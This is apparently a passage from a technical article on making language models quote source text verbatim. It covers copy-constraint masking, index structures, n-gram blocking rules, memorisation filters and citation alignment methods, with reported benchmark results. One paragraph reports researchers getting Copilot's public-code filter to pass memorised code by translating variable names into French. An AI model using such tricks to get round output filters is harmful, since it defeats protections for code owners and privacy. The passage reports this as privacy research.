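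Here Z is 0.005, which means the model put 99.5% of its probability on continuations that the constraint forbids. Software could treat such a low value as a warning, abandon the quote and try a different opening. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes constraints on program code that make the model backtrack when no acceptable program can begin with what it has written. That rule would never apply to a copy constraint, because any passage of the source is acceptable and the model can stop at any point. A developer would have to choose a minimum value for Z instead.

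### Finding the allowed tokens quickly

When the source is a short report, a program can check every place on the list at each step. This becomes slow when the source is a large archive or a server is writing many answers at once, so an index helps.

A suffix automaton indexes the source as a network of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a token. The routes from the start state spell out every passage in the source and no other text. *Suffix Automaton*, from the programming reference dsa-templates, gives a maximum of 2n − 1 states for a text of length n, and explains that each state corresponds to a distinct set of places where a passage can end. In the trial sentence, "drug" and "the drug" both end at words 7 and 13, so they share a state. The two arrows leaving that state, "lowers" and "raises", are the allowed next tokens. The whole sentence needs 19 states, out of a maximum of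 31.

The software follows one arrow to move to the next state, however long the source is. The allowed tokens depend only on the current state, so the software can also store a state's mask and reuse it.

An FM-index is a compressed alternative that suits large archives. It can sort every place in the text by the words before it, reading backward. The places after "the drug" are then next to each other, so two numbers, for the first and last place, identify the whole group, however large. When the model writes another word, the index calculates the two numbers for the longer phrase from stored counts. Each step takes more computation than following an arrow, but the index needs much less memory.

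### What the Guidance library offers

Developers don't have to build this themselves. Guidance is an open-source library for constrained decoding that Microsoft released in 2023. Its masks come from a component called LLGuidance, which also works with vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three popular programs for running models. According to Moskal, Nori and colleagues, in *LLGuidance*, OpenAI had adopted it by May 2025 for Structured Outputs, a feature that makes a model's output fit a developer's JSON schema. (JSON is a standard text format for data, and a schema specifies which fields the data must have.)

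The documentation for LLGuidance describes a substring constraint. The developer supplies a text divided into pieces, and the model may write any unbroken run of them. There are three ways to divide the text:

| Pieces | What the model could quote from the trial sentence |
|---|---|
| Characters | Any run of characters, even "rug lowers blood press" |
| Words, spaces and punctuation marks | Any run of whole words, such as "the drug lowers blood pressure" |
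| Chunks chosen by the developer | Only the whole sentence, if each chunk is a sentence |

Sentence-sized chunks are the safest choice for most quoting, since they also prevent cuts that reverse a sentence's meaning. All three also allow empty quotes, so a developer who wants a quote every time has to rule those out separately.

Speed is rarely a problem. LLGuidance averaged about 50 microseconds per mask in a benchmark of JSON schemas, which didn't test copy constraints. The CPU can compute the mask while the GPU computes the model's probabilities, so the constraint adds almost no delay if the mask is ready first.

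LLGuidance saves time by arranging the model's vocabulary as a tree, in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. After "the drug" and a space, the next letters must start either "lowers" or "raises". The software can therefore discard the whole "re" branch with a single check, which rules out "reduces", "reports" and every other token that begins with "re".

A developer can use a substring constraint only if the program running the model accepts one. If a hosted service accepts only JSON schemas, the schema could list the source's sentences as the permitted values of a quotation field. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* deals with this kind of constraint, where the output must be one string from a fixed list.

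### Tokens, spaces and look-alike characters

The example above treats each word as one token, but real tokenizers can split a word into several. Moskal and colleagues show that the tokenizer for Meta's Llama models splits "ULTIMATE" into "U", "LT" and "IMATE". A vocabulary also contains a token for every byte, the unit in which computers store text, so a model can write the same word with different tokens. It could write "lowers" as one token, as "low" and "ers", or as six separate letters, and the text would look the same to a reader.

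This causes trouble if the software compares token numbers. Many tokenizers have one token for "the" and another for "the" with a space in front. In the trial sentence, "the" follows a space, but a model that has just opened a quotation mark would normally write the version without the space. The constraint would forbid that token, even though the word is right.

Comparing bytes solves this problem and also handles accented letters and emoji, whose several bytes may be split between tokens. But it lets the model split words into unusual tokens, and models see almost only the tokenizer's standard splits during training. When only one continuation is possible, LLGuidance therefore inserts the text itself, using the standard tokens. According to a comment in its source code, leaving the split to the model "generally reduces both quality and speed". With a word-based constraint, LLGuidance can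 insert text only after the first letters have determined the next word.

Before that point, a fragment can commit the model to the wrong word. Suppose the source contains "the drug raises" and "r" is a token. After "the drug" and a space, the constraint allows "r" because "raises" begins with it. The model might generate "r" as the start of "reduces", but would then have to finish the word as "raises". Models rarely spell words out like this, but the mask makes it more likely by removing the ordinary token for "reduces".

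Some characters look alike but are stored differently. A source may have curly apostrophes where the model usually writes straight ones, or store "é" as an "e" followed by a separate accent. Suppose the source says "the drug didn’t lower blood pressure", with a curly apostrophe. The constraint forbids a straight one, so if the model gives the straight one nearly all its probability, closing the quote may become the most likely option left, and the quote would end at "the drug didn". Converting both texts to the same characters before matching avoids this, but the quote may then differ slightly from the original.

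A constraint that wrongly blocks correct text can be worse than no constraint. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) tested this with program code. A constraint that accepted every valid output improved the results of two models and made little difference to a third. Constraints that excluded some valid outputs cut functional correctness by up to 97%. The effect may differ in size for quotes, but these results are a good reason to test a copy constraint on real documents with awkward punctuation.

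### Errors in the source

A copy constraint restricts quotes to the text that the software received, which may differ from the published page. If a scanner had misread "lowers" as "towers" in the trial report, the constraint would block the right word and allow the wrong one. An unconstrained model might well have corrected the mistake.

In a sample contract from the benchmark in *When Copying Is Hard*, the string "201380721_5" interrupts a sentence about representations and warranties. It is probably a document number from the bottom of a page. The expected answer includes the number, so a model that sensibly left it out would fail.

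The sample from a medical article has the opposite problem. The article contains the reference number "[33]", but the expected answer omits it. A strict copy constraint couldn't produce that answer, because it can't skip anything in the middle of a passage. Developers therefore have to decide whether reference numbers and page footers belong in a quote, and clean the source before the software indexes it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study noisy documents, scanning errors or copying in several languages.

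### The October 2026 experiments

Their benchmark has 765 test questions of four kinds. The models had to extract clauses from a contract into JSON, return a passage from a medical article, explain and then reproduce a block of Python code, or copy a long random key. The instructions identified each passage by its heading or opening words, except for the keys, which the models copied whole. The test therefore measured copying and stopping, and not the choice of evidence. An answer passed only if it matched the expected text exactly, apart from blank lines and spaces at either end. (For code, the indentation of the whole block could also shift.)

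The table gives the average share of exact matches for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B:

| Method | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random keys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 13.7% | 62.3% | 76.9% | 54.5% | 51.9% |
| Hard mask | 0.0% | 62.5% | 89.4% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
| Always copy the longest match | 0.0% | 12.4% | 92.9% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| CopySpan, a trained copying component | 3.3% | 19.5% | 85.0% | 20.4% | 32.1% |
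| CopyGen | 23.6% | 86.4% | 82.7% | 88.4% | 70.3% |

The hard mask, modelled on PICARD, an earlier system for constraining database queries, failed on every contract because the clauses had to go inside JSON strings. JSON represents a line break as a backslash followed by "n", whereas the contract has an actual line break, so a mask built from the contract would probably block the correct output. With the contracts excluded, the hard mask averaged 68.8%, compared with 64.6% with no constraint. Nearly all of that gain came from code, but the mask lowered Ministral-8B's code score from 96.1% to 87.8%.

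The average score for random keys didn't change, which is surprising because a strict mask should make it impossible to swap one letter for another. Zhang and colleagues say rule-based methods do poorly because rules can't reliably find where a passage starts and stops. Their mask may also have been looser than the algorithm above. It is hard to tell because their results don't separate wrong characters from wrong boundaries.

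The scores also understate how often the mask produced a usable quote. A model failed the test if it stopped copying a passage one sentence early, even though every word was verbatim.

Zhang and colleagues' CopyGen method encourages copying without enforcing it. It starts once the model's last five tokens match a sequence in the source. A small trained component then decides whether to copy, and another proposes how many tokens. The model scores each proposed token in turn, and a third component adjusts the gap between that token's score and the best alternative's. CopyGen keeps the proposed tokens until it reaches one that, after this adjustment, scores no higher than the best alternative.

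The trained adjustment can encourage or discourage copying, so it can correct both drift in the middle of a passage and overrun at the end. A fixed bonus for source tokens can't work well in both places, because it encourages copying at the end as much as in the middle. When the researchers tried a fixed bonus with Qwen3-8B, the average for contracts, articles and code rose only from 58.0% to 59.5%, while the trained adjustment raised it to 72.9%.

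CopyGen can also accept long runs of tokens at once, which raised the average speed from 59 to 901 tokens per second. But its adjustment has a maximum size, so a model that gives a wrong word a high enough probability will still write it. CopyGen also helps little with short quotes. "The drug raises heart rate" has five words, so with one token per word the model would finish the quote before CopyGen could start copying.

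Ordinary fine-tuning helped more than any of these methods. After training on 658 to 2,250 examples of each task, the three models averaged 91.3% with no constraint and 95.2% with CopyGen. The test questions were of the same kinds as the training examples, so the gain may be smaller on other documents. CopyGen did not always help with kinds of text it wasn't trained on. A version trained for Qwen3-8B on only articles and code made no difference on contracts.

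Larger models didn't remove the problem either. DeepSeek V4 Pro copied 99.2% of the random keys exactly but only 56.0% of the contract clauses. It can evidently reproduce long strings, so its errors on contracts probably come more from boundaries and formatting.

### When the first words lead to the wrong passage

A model that chooses its own evidence can pick the wrong first word. Under a copy constraint, each word narrows the set of passages the model could be quoting, so it can't switch to a different subject later.

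*LegalSearchLM* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2025) describes a failure of constrained decoding in a system that searches 1.2 million Korean criminal cases. The model reads one case and writes out the legally important facts, but it can only write text that appears somewhere in the archive. The system then returns the cases that contain this text. If the model begins with a date or a place, it can only reproduce passages that begin the same way, so the search misses relevant cases about the same crime on other dates or in other places.

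Kim and colleagues trained the model on examples that begin with legally informative words. On average, 68% of the system's top five results were relevant, compared with 62% for the best rival. On a stricter test of relevance, it scored 35% and the best rival 34%. These comparisons cover the whole system, so they don't show how much the change to the opening words contributed.

The same thing could happen in a single long document. A quote from the full trial report that began "In March" might have to continue with a sentence about recruiting patients, even if the relevant sentence was about results. Letting the model identify the relevant passage before the constraint takes effect should reduce this risk. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) cites several studies in which hard masks made models worse at certain tasks. LLGuidance lets developers leave the model's reasoning unconstrained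 and apply the rules only to what follows.

### How step-by-step masking distorts the choice

Masking one word at a time can also change which passage the model is likely to quote. Suppose the software allows only two quotes, "the drug lowers blood pressure" and "the drug raises heart rate", but without masking the model's most likely output is the false sentence "the drug lowers heart rate". After "the drug", the model gives "lowers" a probability of 0.6 and "raises" 0.4. After either verb, it gives "heart" 0.95 and "blood" 0.05. Assume the last word is then certain.

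Without a constraint, the model would write the quote about blood pressure with probability 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and the one about heart rate with probability 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. Most of the remaining probability would go to "the drug lowers heart rate", which isn't in the source. If the software let the model write freely many times and kept only the genuine quotes, 93% of them would be about heart rate.

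Step-by-step masking gives a very different result. The model writes "lowers" 60% of the time. The mask then blocks "heart", which raises the probability of "blood" from 0.05 to 1, so 60% of the quotes are about blood pressure, or all of them at temperature 0.

This happens because each step divides by Z, so a finished quote's probability under the mask is its original probability divided by the product of the Z values. That gives 0.03/0.05 = 0.6 for the blood-pressure quote and 0.38/0.95 = 0.4 for the heart-rate quote. The method therefore favors quotes that contain a word to which the model gave a very low probability.

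*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that uses a form of sequential Monte Carlo, a general method for sampling in stages. The model writes several drafts at once, and the software gives each draft a weight. With an ordinary mask, the weight at each step is Z. The software then draws a new set of drafts in proportion to the weights, so some drafts continue in several copies and others disappear.

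With ten drafts in the example, about six would contain "lowers" and four "raises". At the next word, each "lowers" draft would get a weight of 0.05 and each "raises" draft 0.95. The totals are 0.3 and 3.8, so on average 93% of the new drafts would contain "raises", the same share as in the free-writing calculation. The method is less reliable with few drafts. With only four, all would start with "lowers" about 13% of the time, and redrawing could not bring "raises" back.

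Dang and colleagues also developed masks that look ahead. One forbids tokens that leave no way to finish a valid output within the length limit. Another uses a small statistical model to estimate how likely each token is to lead to a valid output. They tested these on a task in which Llama 3.1 8B had to write commands for other software in JSON:

| Method | Accuracy, 1 draft | Accuracy, 16 drafts | Time per token, relative to no constraint |
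|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step mask | 66.4% | 69.7% | 1.08× |
| Look-ahead with the largest statistical model | 66.5% | 71.6% | 10.2× |

Most of the improvement came from writing more drafts. A smaller statistical model did almost as well with 16 drafts, at 71.5%, and took 3.11 times as long per token as unconstrained writing. The simpler look-ahead mask took little longer than the ordinary one, at 1.10 times. Both kinds of look-ahead produced valid JSON every time, while the step-by-step mask did so about 95% of the time.

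That last benefit matters less for quotes, because a quote that stops early is still verbatim, while JSON is useless if the model reaches its length limit before the final bracket. It would matter if the constraint required whole sentences. The distortion affects quotes just as much as JSON, but these experiments don't measure it in quotes, so the size of the benefit for quoting is unknown.

### The exact guarantee

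A correctly built copy constraint guarantees that whatever the model writes between the opening and closing marks is one unbroken passage of the permitted text. This holds however strongly the model favors other words, but it depends on several conditions:

- **The permitted text contains only the source.** If a developer permitted anything in the context, the model could quote a worked example or a paraphrase from its own reasoning. When there are several documents, the software must also restrict each quote to the one that the model names.
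- **The mask applies to every token of the quote, and the software never adds new starting places partway through.** Otherwise the model could join fragments, as the looser reading of GopherCite's rule would allow.
- **The permitted text is accurate.** The constraint will faithfully reproduce scanning errors, missing words and stray page numbers.
- **Nothing changes the quote afterwards.** An AI editing pass like the one Rosenbaum describes could alter the words after the constraint had done its job.

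The guarantee doesn't extend to whether the passage is relevant, whether it supports the claim, or whether its meaning survives outside its original sentence.

The constraint doesn't apply to text outside the marked quotes. The model can still write there that researchers found the drug "reduces blood pressure", even if those words aren't in the source, and the ordinary quotation marks will look just as trustworthy to a reader. Developers can forbid quotation marks outside the constrained field, or display the enforced quotes in a style that the model can't imitate. Neither measure would stop the model from misreporting the finding in a sentence without quotation marks.

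## The opposite rule: blocking text already in the prompt

One proposed remedy for hallucinated quotations is to stop the model from writing any run of n tokens that already appears in its prompt. When the prompt contains the source text, this rule prevents accurate quotes of n or more tokens but not invented ones.

The proposal has some appeal because a model can copy wording from a worked example into a quotation. A blocking rule can prevent this, but only if a developer applies it to the examples and exempts the source.

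### A cure for repetitive chatbots

Researchers developed blocking rules because language models tend to repeat themselves. The older version checks only the model's own output. *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2018) describes the 2017 implementation by Paulus and colleagues, which keeps several drafts at once and discards any draft in which the same n-gram appears twice. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) also considered blocking 3-grams from earlier in the conversation, whichever speaker had used them.

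Blocking text that repeats the model's earlier output still lets it quote a sentence once, but blocking text that repeats the prompt prevents it from quoting the sentence at all.

Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the documentation for a popular library for running open models, describes a setting for each version and a third that does the reverse:

| Setting | Effect | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
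| `no_repeat_ngram_size` | Blocks n-grams that have already appeared in the text | More varied output |
| `encoder_no_repeat_ngram_size` | Blocks n-grams from the prompt | "Chattiness" |
| `encoder_repetition_penalty`, set above 1 | Makes tokens from the prompt more likely | Less hallucination when the answer should come from the input |

Most current language models treat the prompt and the answer as one continuous text, so with these models the first setting also counts n-grams in the prompt. A developer who turns it on to stop a model from repeating itself will also stop it from quoting the user's document.

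Hugging Face illustrates the second setting with a small model that plays Bob in a conversation. Alice says she loves cats and asks what Bob loves. Without the setting, Bob repeats her words. With n set to 2, he replies that his cats are very cute. This reply suits a conversation better, but a user who asked for Alice's exact words would want the first one.

The third setting is meant to reduce hallucination by pushing the model toward the prompt's words. MindNLP's *Logits process*, the documentation for a similar library, names the parameter `hallucination_penalty`. The setting is crude because it favors single words whether or not they fit. In Hugging Face's example, the prompt mentions Alice and Bob and asks for the third member's name. The model correctly answers that the name was not mentioned, but answers "Bob" when the setting is on. In *BLooP*, Iyer and Caragea instead encourage pairs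 of consecutive tokens from the source, and report that this improves a small model's summaries.

### The trial sentence with n = 3

Before the model starts writing, the software lists every n-gram in the prompt and files each one under its first n − 1 tokens. It then repeats three steps:

1. Take the last n − 1 tokens the model has written.
2. Look them up in the list to find every token that follows them in the prompt.
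3. Set the scores of those tokens to negative infinity, then draw the next token from the rest.

To block repeated output as well, the software adds each new n-gram to the list as the model writes.

The trial sentence, "we found no evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure but the drug raises heart rate", contains fourteen 3-grams. Two of them begin with "the drug", so after those words the rule forbids both "lowers" and "raises".

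Suppose the model has opened a quotation with "the drug" and gives "lowers" a probability of 0.90, "reduces" 0.07, "raises" 0.02 and everything else 0.01. Blocking "lowers" and "raises" leaves a total of 0.08, so the probability of "reduces" rises to 0.07/0.08, or about 88%. The model can no longer choose the right word, which it would otherwise have chosen 90% of the time. The pair "drug reduces" isn't in the source, so the rule allows any word after it, and the model can finish with "blood pressure" and close the quotation marks. The rule has then caused the model to alter the quote to "the drug reduces blood pressure".

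Copying from the start of the sentence fails even sooner. After "we found", the rule forbids only the word "no". The model might write "little" instead, or it might reverse the finding by skipping the word and continuing with "evidence that".

No choice of n avoids the problem. If the model copied n tokens in a row, they would form an n-gram from the prompt, and the rule blocks the last token of every such n-gram. The longest exact run is therefore n − 1 tokens, and any longer quotation must be inexact. Raising n only moves the point at which the copy breaks:

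| n | Longest exact copy from the start of the sentence | Next word, which the rule blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "we" | "found" |
| 3 | "we found" | "no" |
| 4 | "we found no" | "evidence" |
| 10 | "we found no evidence that the drug lowers blood" | "pressure" |

The same reasoning applies to a longer quote. Every block of n tokens needs at least one change, so when n is 3, a model that only substitutes words must change at least five of the sixteen words. One version with exactly five changes is "we found scant evidence that this drug lowers arterial pressure but this drug raises pulse rate". The rule doesn't stop the model from putting quotation marks around this altered version.

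The rule compares tokens, so with a real tokenizer, a model could get around it and produce an exact quote by writing "lowers" as "low" and "ers", but this is not a dependable way to quote.

### Stopping loops and forcing new wording

Blocking rules do reduce repetition, though at a high price. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested one with n = 4 on three small models. Without it, 12.4% of the tokens the models wrote extended a run of at least four tokens that had already appeared. With it, the figure was 4.3%. (That remainder is odd, because a strict rule with n = 4 should make such runs impossible, so their implementation may have been looser than the algorithm above.)

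They also measured what the rule did to the abilities of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a larger open model:

| Test | No rule | Blocking rule, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 8.95 | 8.12 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.1% | 81.2% |

The paper doesn't isolate the cause of these losses. A likely cause is that a model solving a problem step by step needs to restate parts of the question and reuse its own phrases. The MMLU prompts also contained five worked examples, and the rule may have stopped the model from following their format.

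Weidmann and colleagues call hard blocking "untenable" for systems that must reproduce source passages verbatim. Their alternative, DRY, lowers a token's score if the token would continue a sequence from earlier in the context. Once at least two tokens match, DRY subtracts 0.8 × 1.75^(m − 2), where m is the number of tokens that already match. DRY left the three test scores almost unchanged.

DRY is still a poor choice for long quotes. After two matching tokens, the penalty is 0.8, which divides the next source token's odds by about 2.2. After five, it divides them by about 73. After ten, the penalty itself is about 70, which is probably too large for the right token to be chosen under any model. A quote such as "the drug raises heart rate" might come out intact, but a full sentence probably wouldn't. In the experiments, DRY looked back only 1,024 tokens, so it would not penalize a quote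 from further back in a long document. Weidmann and colleagues count it as a benefit that DRY reduced repeated sequences on prompts that asked for exact copying, but those sequences may have been the copies the prompts asked for.

Some tasks, such as paraphrasing, require new wording. *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models* (2020) uses blocking to make a model reword a sentence. When the model writes a token from the source, the software can block the token that follows it in the source for a single step. The model can still use the blocked word later, so "I like apples and oranges" can become "I like oranges and apples". This would be impossible if the software banned every source word.

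A setting between 0 and 1 controls how often the software blocks a pair of tokens that already appears in the prompt. At 0 the model will probably copy the whole sentence, and at 1 the wording changes drastically. The researchers chose 0.5. They blocked only pairs because this also blocks longer copies, since any copied sequence of three tokens ends in a copied pair. At a setting of 1, the method would forbid even the phrase "heart rate" from the trial sentence.

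### The same rule applied to training text

A model can also reproduce text that it memorized in training, which may expose private information or infringe copyright. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a blocking rule meant to prevent this by checking output against the training data instead of the prompt. The method, MemFree, checks whether each new token would complete a 10-gram from the training data and, if so, picks another token.

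The training data took up 800 gigabytes, so they stored the 10-grams that occurred at least ten times in a Bloom filter, a compact list that never misses an entry but sometimes flags text that isn't on it. The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes. They then gave GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion parameters, excerpts from its training data to continue. It continued more than 12,000 of them exactly without MemFree, and 4 with it. Those 4 occurred too rarely in the training data to be in the filter.

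MemFree also made the continuations less similar to the originals on average, but many near copies remained. Most 50-token continuations needed fewer than five changes to pass the filter. When the filter rejected "Wildlife" in the name of a California agency, the model built the word from smaller tokens and wrote "Wildife". Elsewhere "claim" became "claims", and "at least" became "at lest".

One example is a misquoted law. The text introduces a Pennsylvania statute with "provides in pertinent part" and quotes it up to the rights of a parent in regard to a child. The statute continues "may be terminated". The filter rejected "may", the correct next word, and the model wrote "are not terminated by a proceeding". GPT-Neo might have misquoted the statute even without the filter.

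GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a similar weakness. Its optional filter withheld suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues got around it by translating a famous function's variable names into French, after which Copilot reproduced the rest of the function.

Near copies are also common when nothing blocks exact ones. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts a training passage as extractable if a model has at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it from its opening. For the open model OLMo 2 32B, 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages tested were extractable word for word, and 2.57% were extractable if a few tokens could differ. In some cases, a model had no chance of reproducing a passage exactly but more than an 85% chance of nearly reproducing it.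 A model quoting such a passage from memory would usually misquote it.

A near copy fails to protect privacy because it still reveals most of the original, and it fails as a quotation because a few words are wrong.

### Using both rules with one prompt

A blocking rule suits text that must differ from the source, so it conflicts with a copy constraint, which suits text that must match it. Applying both to the same words would cut the quote short. After "the drug", the blocking rule would remove both verbs that the copy constraint allows, leaving only the closing quotation mark. With n = 3, every quote would end after at most two words.

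The two rules can work together if they cover different parts of the prompt and different parts of the answer. The copy constraint would apply inside marked quotes, and the blocking rule would forbid n-grams from the worked examples everywhere else in the answer.

The software needs to leave unblocked any n-grams that the examples share with the source. In the worked example from the chain-of-thought section, "the drug lowers blood pressure in older patients", the first three 3-grams, from "the drug lowers" to "lowers blood pressure", also occur in the trial sentence. Blocking them would make it hard for the model to discuss the real trial. The remaining three come only from the example, and blocking them stops the model from following "blood pressure" with "in older patients". The model could still write "among older patients", because the rule blocks only the example's wording.

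Hugging Face's blocking settings apply to the whole answer, so they can't use a different rule inside marked quotes. The library also accepts a function that returns the permitted tokens at each step. A developer could write one that checks whether the model is inside a marked quote and applies the right rule.

A rule that blocks the model from repeating its own output would also have to switch off inside quotation marks. Otherwise, a model that first copied the relevant passages into its reasoning, as some prompts instruct, could not quote them in its answer.

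A developer might also want to block long runs of source text outside the marked quotes, so that the model can't copy whole sentences without attribution. Setting n to around 10 would still allow short phrases such as "the drug raises heart rate". But if the model put ordinary quotation marks around a longer passage, the rule would force it to misquote the source, so the developer would also need to forbid quotation marks outside the marked quotes.

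## FullCite: prompting, constraint and later alignment compared

In later alignment, the model writes an approximate quote and software replaces it with the closest passage from the source. This produces exact quotes without restricting the model's words. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a copy constraint and with asking the model for verbatim text. In the paper's system, FullCite, alignment selected better evidence than the constraint for both models on all three sets of questions. But at least part of its lead probably comes from how often each version gave up on a question.

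### One misquoted sentence, three procedures

FullCite asks the model to follow every claim with a citation in curly braces that contains a document's identifier and a verbatim snippet from that document. In the paper's example, the source has a sixteen-word sentence that begins "Inclusive and culturally responsible learning environments affirm students value". The model copied it correctly except for one word, writing "responsive" instead of "responsible".

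With prompting alone, the wrong word stays in the answer.

With the constraint, a program tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a snippet, and allows only source text in the snippet. According to the paper, it would reject the quote at "responsive" and restart the whole answer at a higher temperature. The temperature starts at 0.7 and rises by 0.5 for each of up to three retries, so the last attempt runs at 2.2, which makes word choice very erratic. If every attempt fails, the system replies that it cannot answer from the documents. An ordinary mask would block "responsive" without a restart.

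With alignment, software looks for the passage in the cited document that is most similar to the snippet. It measures similarity with the Jaccard score, which is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The draft and the real sentence share 13 words out of 15, which gives 0.87. This is above FullCite's threshold of 0.7, so the software inserts the real sentence, which contains the word "responsible".

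The example is more unusual than the paper suggests, because a few sentences earlier the source has what looks like a heading, "Inclusive and culturally responsive learning environments", which runs straight into a remark about teachers. A strict copy constraint would have allowed "responsive" but blocked "affirm", so the model could only have stopped at the end of the heading or continued into the remark. Alignment clearly does better here. The heading also suggests that "responsible" is a mistake in the source, which the model corrected.

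### How loose a match can be

Alignment can also accept drafts with serious errors, and systems differ in how much mismatch they allow. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Preserving Alignment for Robust Evidence Localization in Scientific PDFs*, count the words that appear in both texts in the same order, divide by the length of the longer text, and require a score of at least 0.8. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) allows changed, missing or added tokens up to 15% of the quote's length.

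Applying the three rules to misquotations of the trial sentence, "we found no evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure but the drug raises heart rate", gives these results:

| Draft quotation | FullCite (at least 0.7) | Liu and colleagues (at least 0.8) | *A Unifying Scheme* (at most 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "we found evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure" | 0.90, accepted | 0.90, accepted | 11%, accepted |
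| "the drug raises blood pressure but the drug lowers heart rate" | 1.00, accepted | 0.82, accepted | 18%, rejected |
| "the drug lowers heart rate" | 0.67, rejected | 0.80, accepted | 20%, rejected |

The second draft swaps the verbs and still gets a perfect score from FullCite, because Jaccard similarity ignores word order. A quote with one wrong word passes only if it has at least six distinct words.

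In the first case, FullCite would restore the missing "no". The quote would then be accurate, but it would still follow the model's claim that the drug works. The alignment software would not detect this contradiction because it compares the quote only with the source, though a careful reader would notice it.

Matching quotes to their source requires some tolerance, particularly with PDFs, which often split words across lines and garble symbols. Liu and colleagues tried to locate 18,580 evidence quotes in 1,020 chemistry papers. Ordinary text search found 43.6% of them, while alignment found 92.6%. Reviewers judged the highlighted passage exactly right in 91.9% of cases. Alignment can also be used to check quotes instead of repairing them. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether research is new, flags quotes it can't match and withdraws any finding of prior work that has no verified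 quote.

### Questions, models and scores

Yeginbergen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, two small open models, on three datasets:

- **ASQA** has 580 ambiguous factual questions, with an average of 1.6 Wikipedia passages each.
- **BioASQ** has 678 biomedical questions, with five documents each.
- **ExpertQA** has 1,519 questions from 32 fields, with an average of 3.3 documents each.

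BioASQ already marks the passages that answer each question. For the other two datasets, GPT-5.4-mini extracted the passages, and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers dropped about 850 questions because the documents contained no explicit evidence.

The document score combines the share of cited documents that are relevant with the share of relevant documents that the model cites. A model can therefore lose points by citing too few relevant documents. For example, if all five BioASQ documents were relevant and a model cited only two, it would score 57%. This matters because 81.8% of the prompted BioASQ citations went to the first two documents.

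The span score measures how well the quoted passages match the marked ones, though the paper doesn't give the formula. The third score, for faithfulness, is a small language model's estimate of how similar in meaning each claim is to its quote.

### A mixed outcome

Each cell gives the document, span and similarity scores in that order:

| Dataset and model | Prompting | Constraint | Later alignment |
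|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Qwen | 33.87 / 12.80 / 56.55 | 74.59 / 55.11 / 51.60 | 80.98 / 61.87 / 52.17 |
| ASQA, Gemma | 18.16 / 12.42 / 63.56 | 39.43 / 29.99 / 72.16 | 53.17 / 41.80 / 73.46 |
| BioASQ, Qwen | 58.08 / 6.18 / 64.89 | 43.37 / 17.35 / 53.53 | 49.25 / 24.23 / 56.75 |
| BioASQ, Gemma | 36.57 / 28.84 / 69.43 | 38.91 / 20.76 / 76.12 | 43.37 / 20.90 / 71.89 |
| ExpertQA, Qwen | 56.42 / 5.56 / 64.61 | 65.80 / 27.23 / 53.54 | 53.92 / 28.44 / 56.82 |
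| ExpertQA, Gemma | 42.15 / 16.01 / 69.16 | 56.06 / 27.34 / 67.99 | 44.18 / 30.13 / 69.02 |

On BioASQ, alignment raised Qwen's span score from 6.18 to 24.23 but lowered its document score from 58.08 to 49.25. The effect was reversed for Gemma, whose span score fell from 28.84 to 20.90 while its document score rose from 36.57 to 43.37. The paper's discussion applies this reversal to both BioASQ and ExpertQA, but it appears only on BioASQ, since both of Gemma's scores rose on ExpertQA.

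Alignment's span scores were 0.14 to almost 12 points higher than the constraint's. The researchers report no margins of error, and sampling at temperature 0.7 would give different answers in a second run, so the smallest gaps are weak evidence that alignment is better. On ExpertQA, the constraint's document scores were about 12 points higher for each model.

### Retries and refusals

Qwen's span score on ASQA rose from 12.80 with prompting to 61.87 with later alignment. This is more likely because the prompted model often left out citations than because alignment fixed a word or two in the quotes. If the score measures overlap, a near-verbatim quote should have scored well even before alignment. Only the constrained and aligned versions required a valid citation and made the model try again when it was missing. On ASQA, 15.3% of prompted answers cited every relevant document, compared with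 28.2% for the constraint and 39.9% for alignment. A cleaner test would be to run the alignment software on the drafts that prompting had already produced.

Refusals complicate the comparison between alignment and the constraint. On ASQA, the system gave up on 41.7% of questions with alignment and 56.6% with the constraint. The paper doesn't name the model behind these rates, but they fit Gemma's scores if a refusal counts as zero. On that assumption they can't be Qwen's, because a model that answered only 43.4% of the questions could not reach a document score of 74.59. Dividing Gemma's scores by the share of questions answered gives a document score of about 91 for both methods, and span scores of 72 for alignment and 69 for the constraint. If this reading is right, the constraint's quotes were nearly as good, and it scored lower mostly because it gave up more often. Restarting at ever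 higher temperatures may have increased its refusals.

Enforcing citations also affected the answers. On BioASQ's yes/no questions, the score for correct answers fell from 81.77 with prompting to 69.47 with alignment and 63.88 with the constraint. Yeginbergen and colleagues discount prompting's lead because the prompted model often cited nothing on these questions. This is fair if an answer without evidence is worthless, but a user who mainly needs the right answer would still be worse off with alignment or the constraint. On BioASQ's short factual questions, scores rose from 42.22 with prompting to about 52 with either of the other methods.

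### ReClaim and a plain search

The researchers also ran two rival methods. ReClaim, from Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ground Every Sentence*, uses a copy constraint that permits only whole source sentences. The other method has Gemma answer without quotes, then searches the documents for the sentences that best match the answer. These are their span scores:

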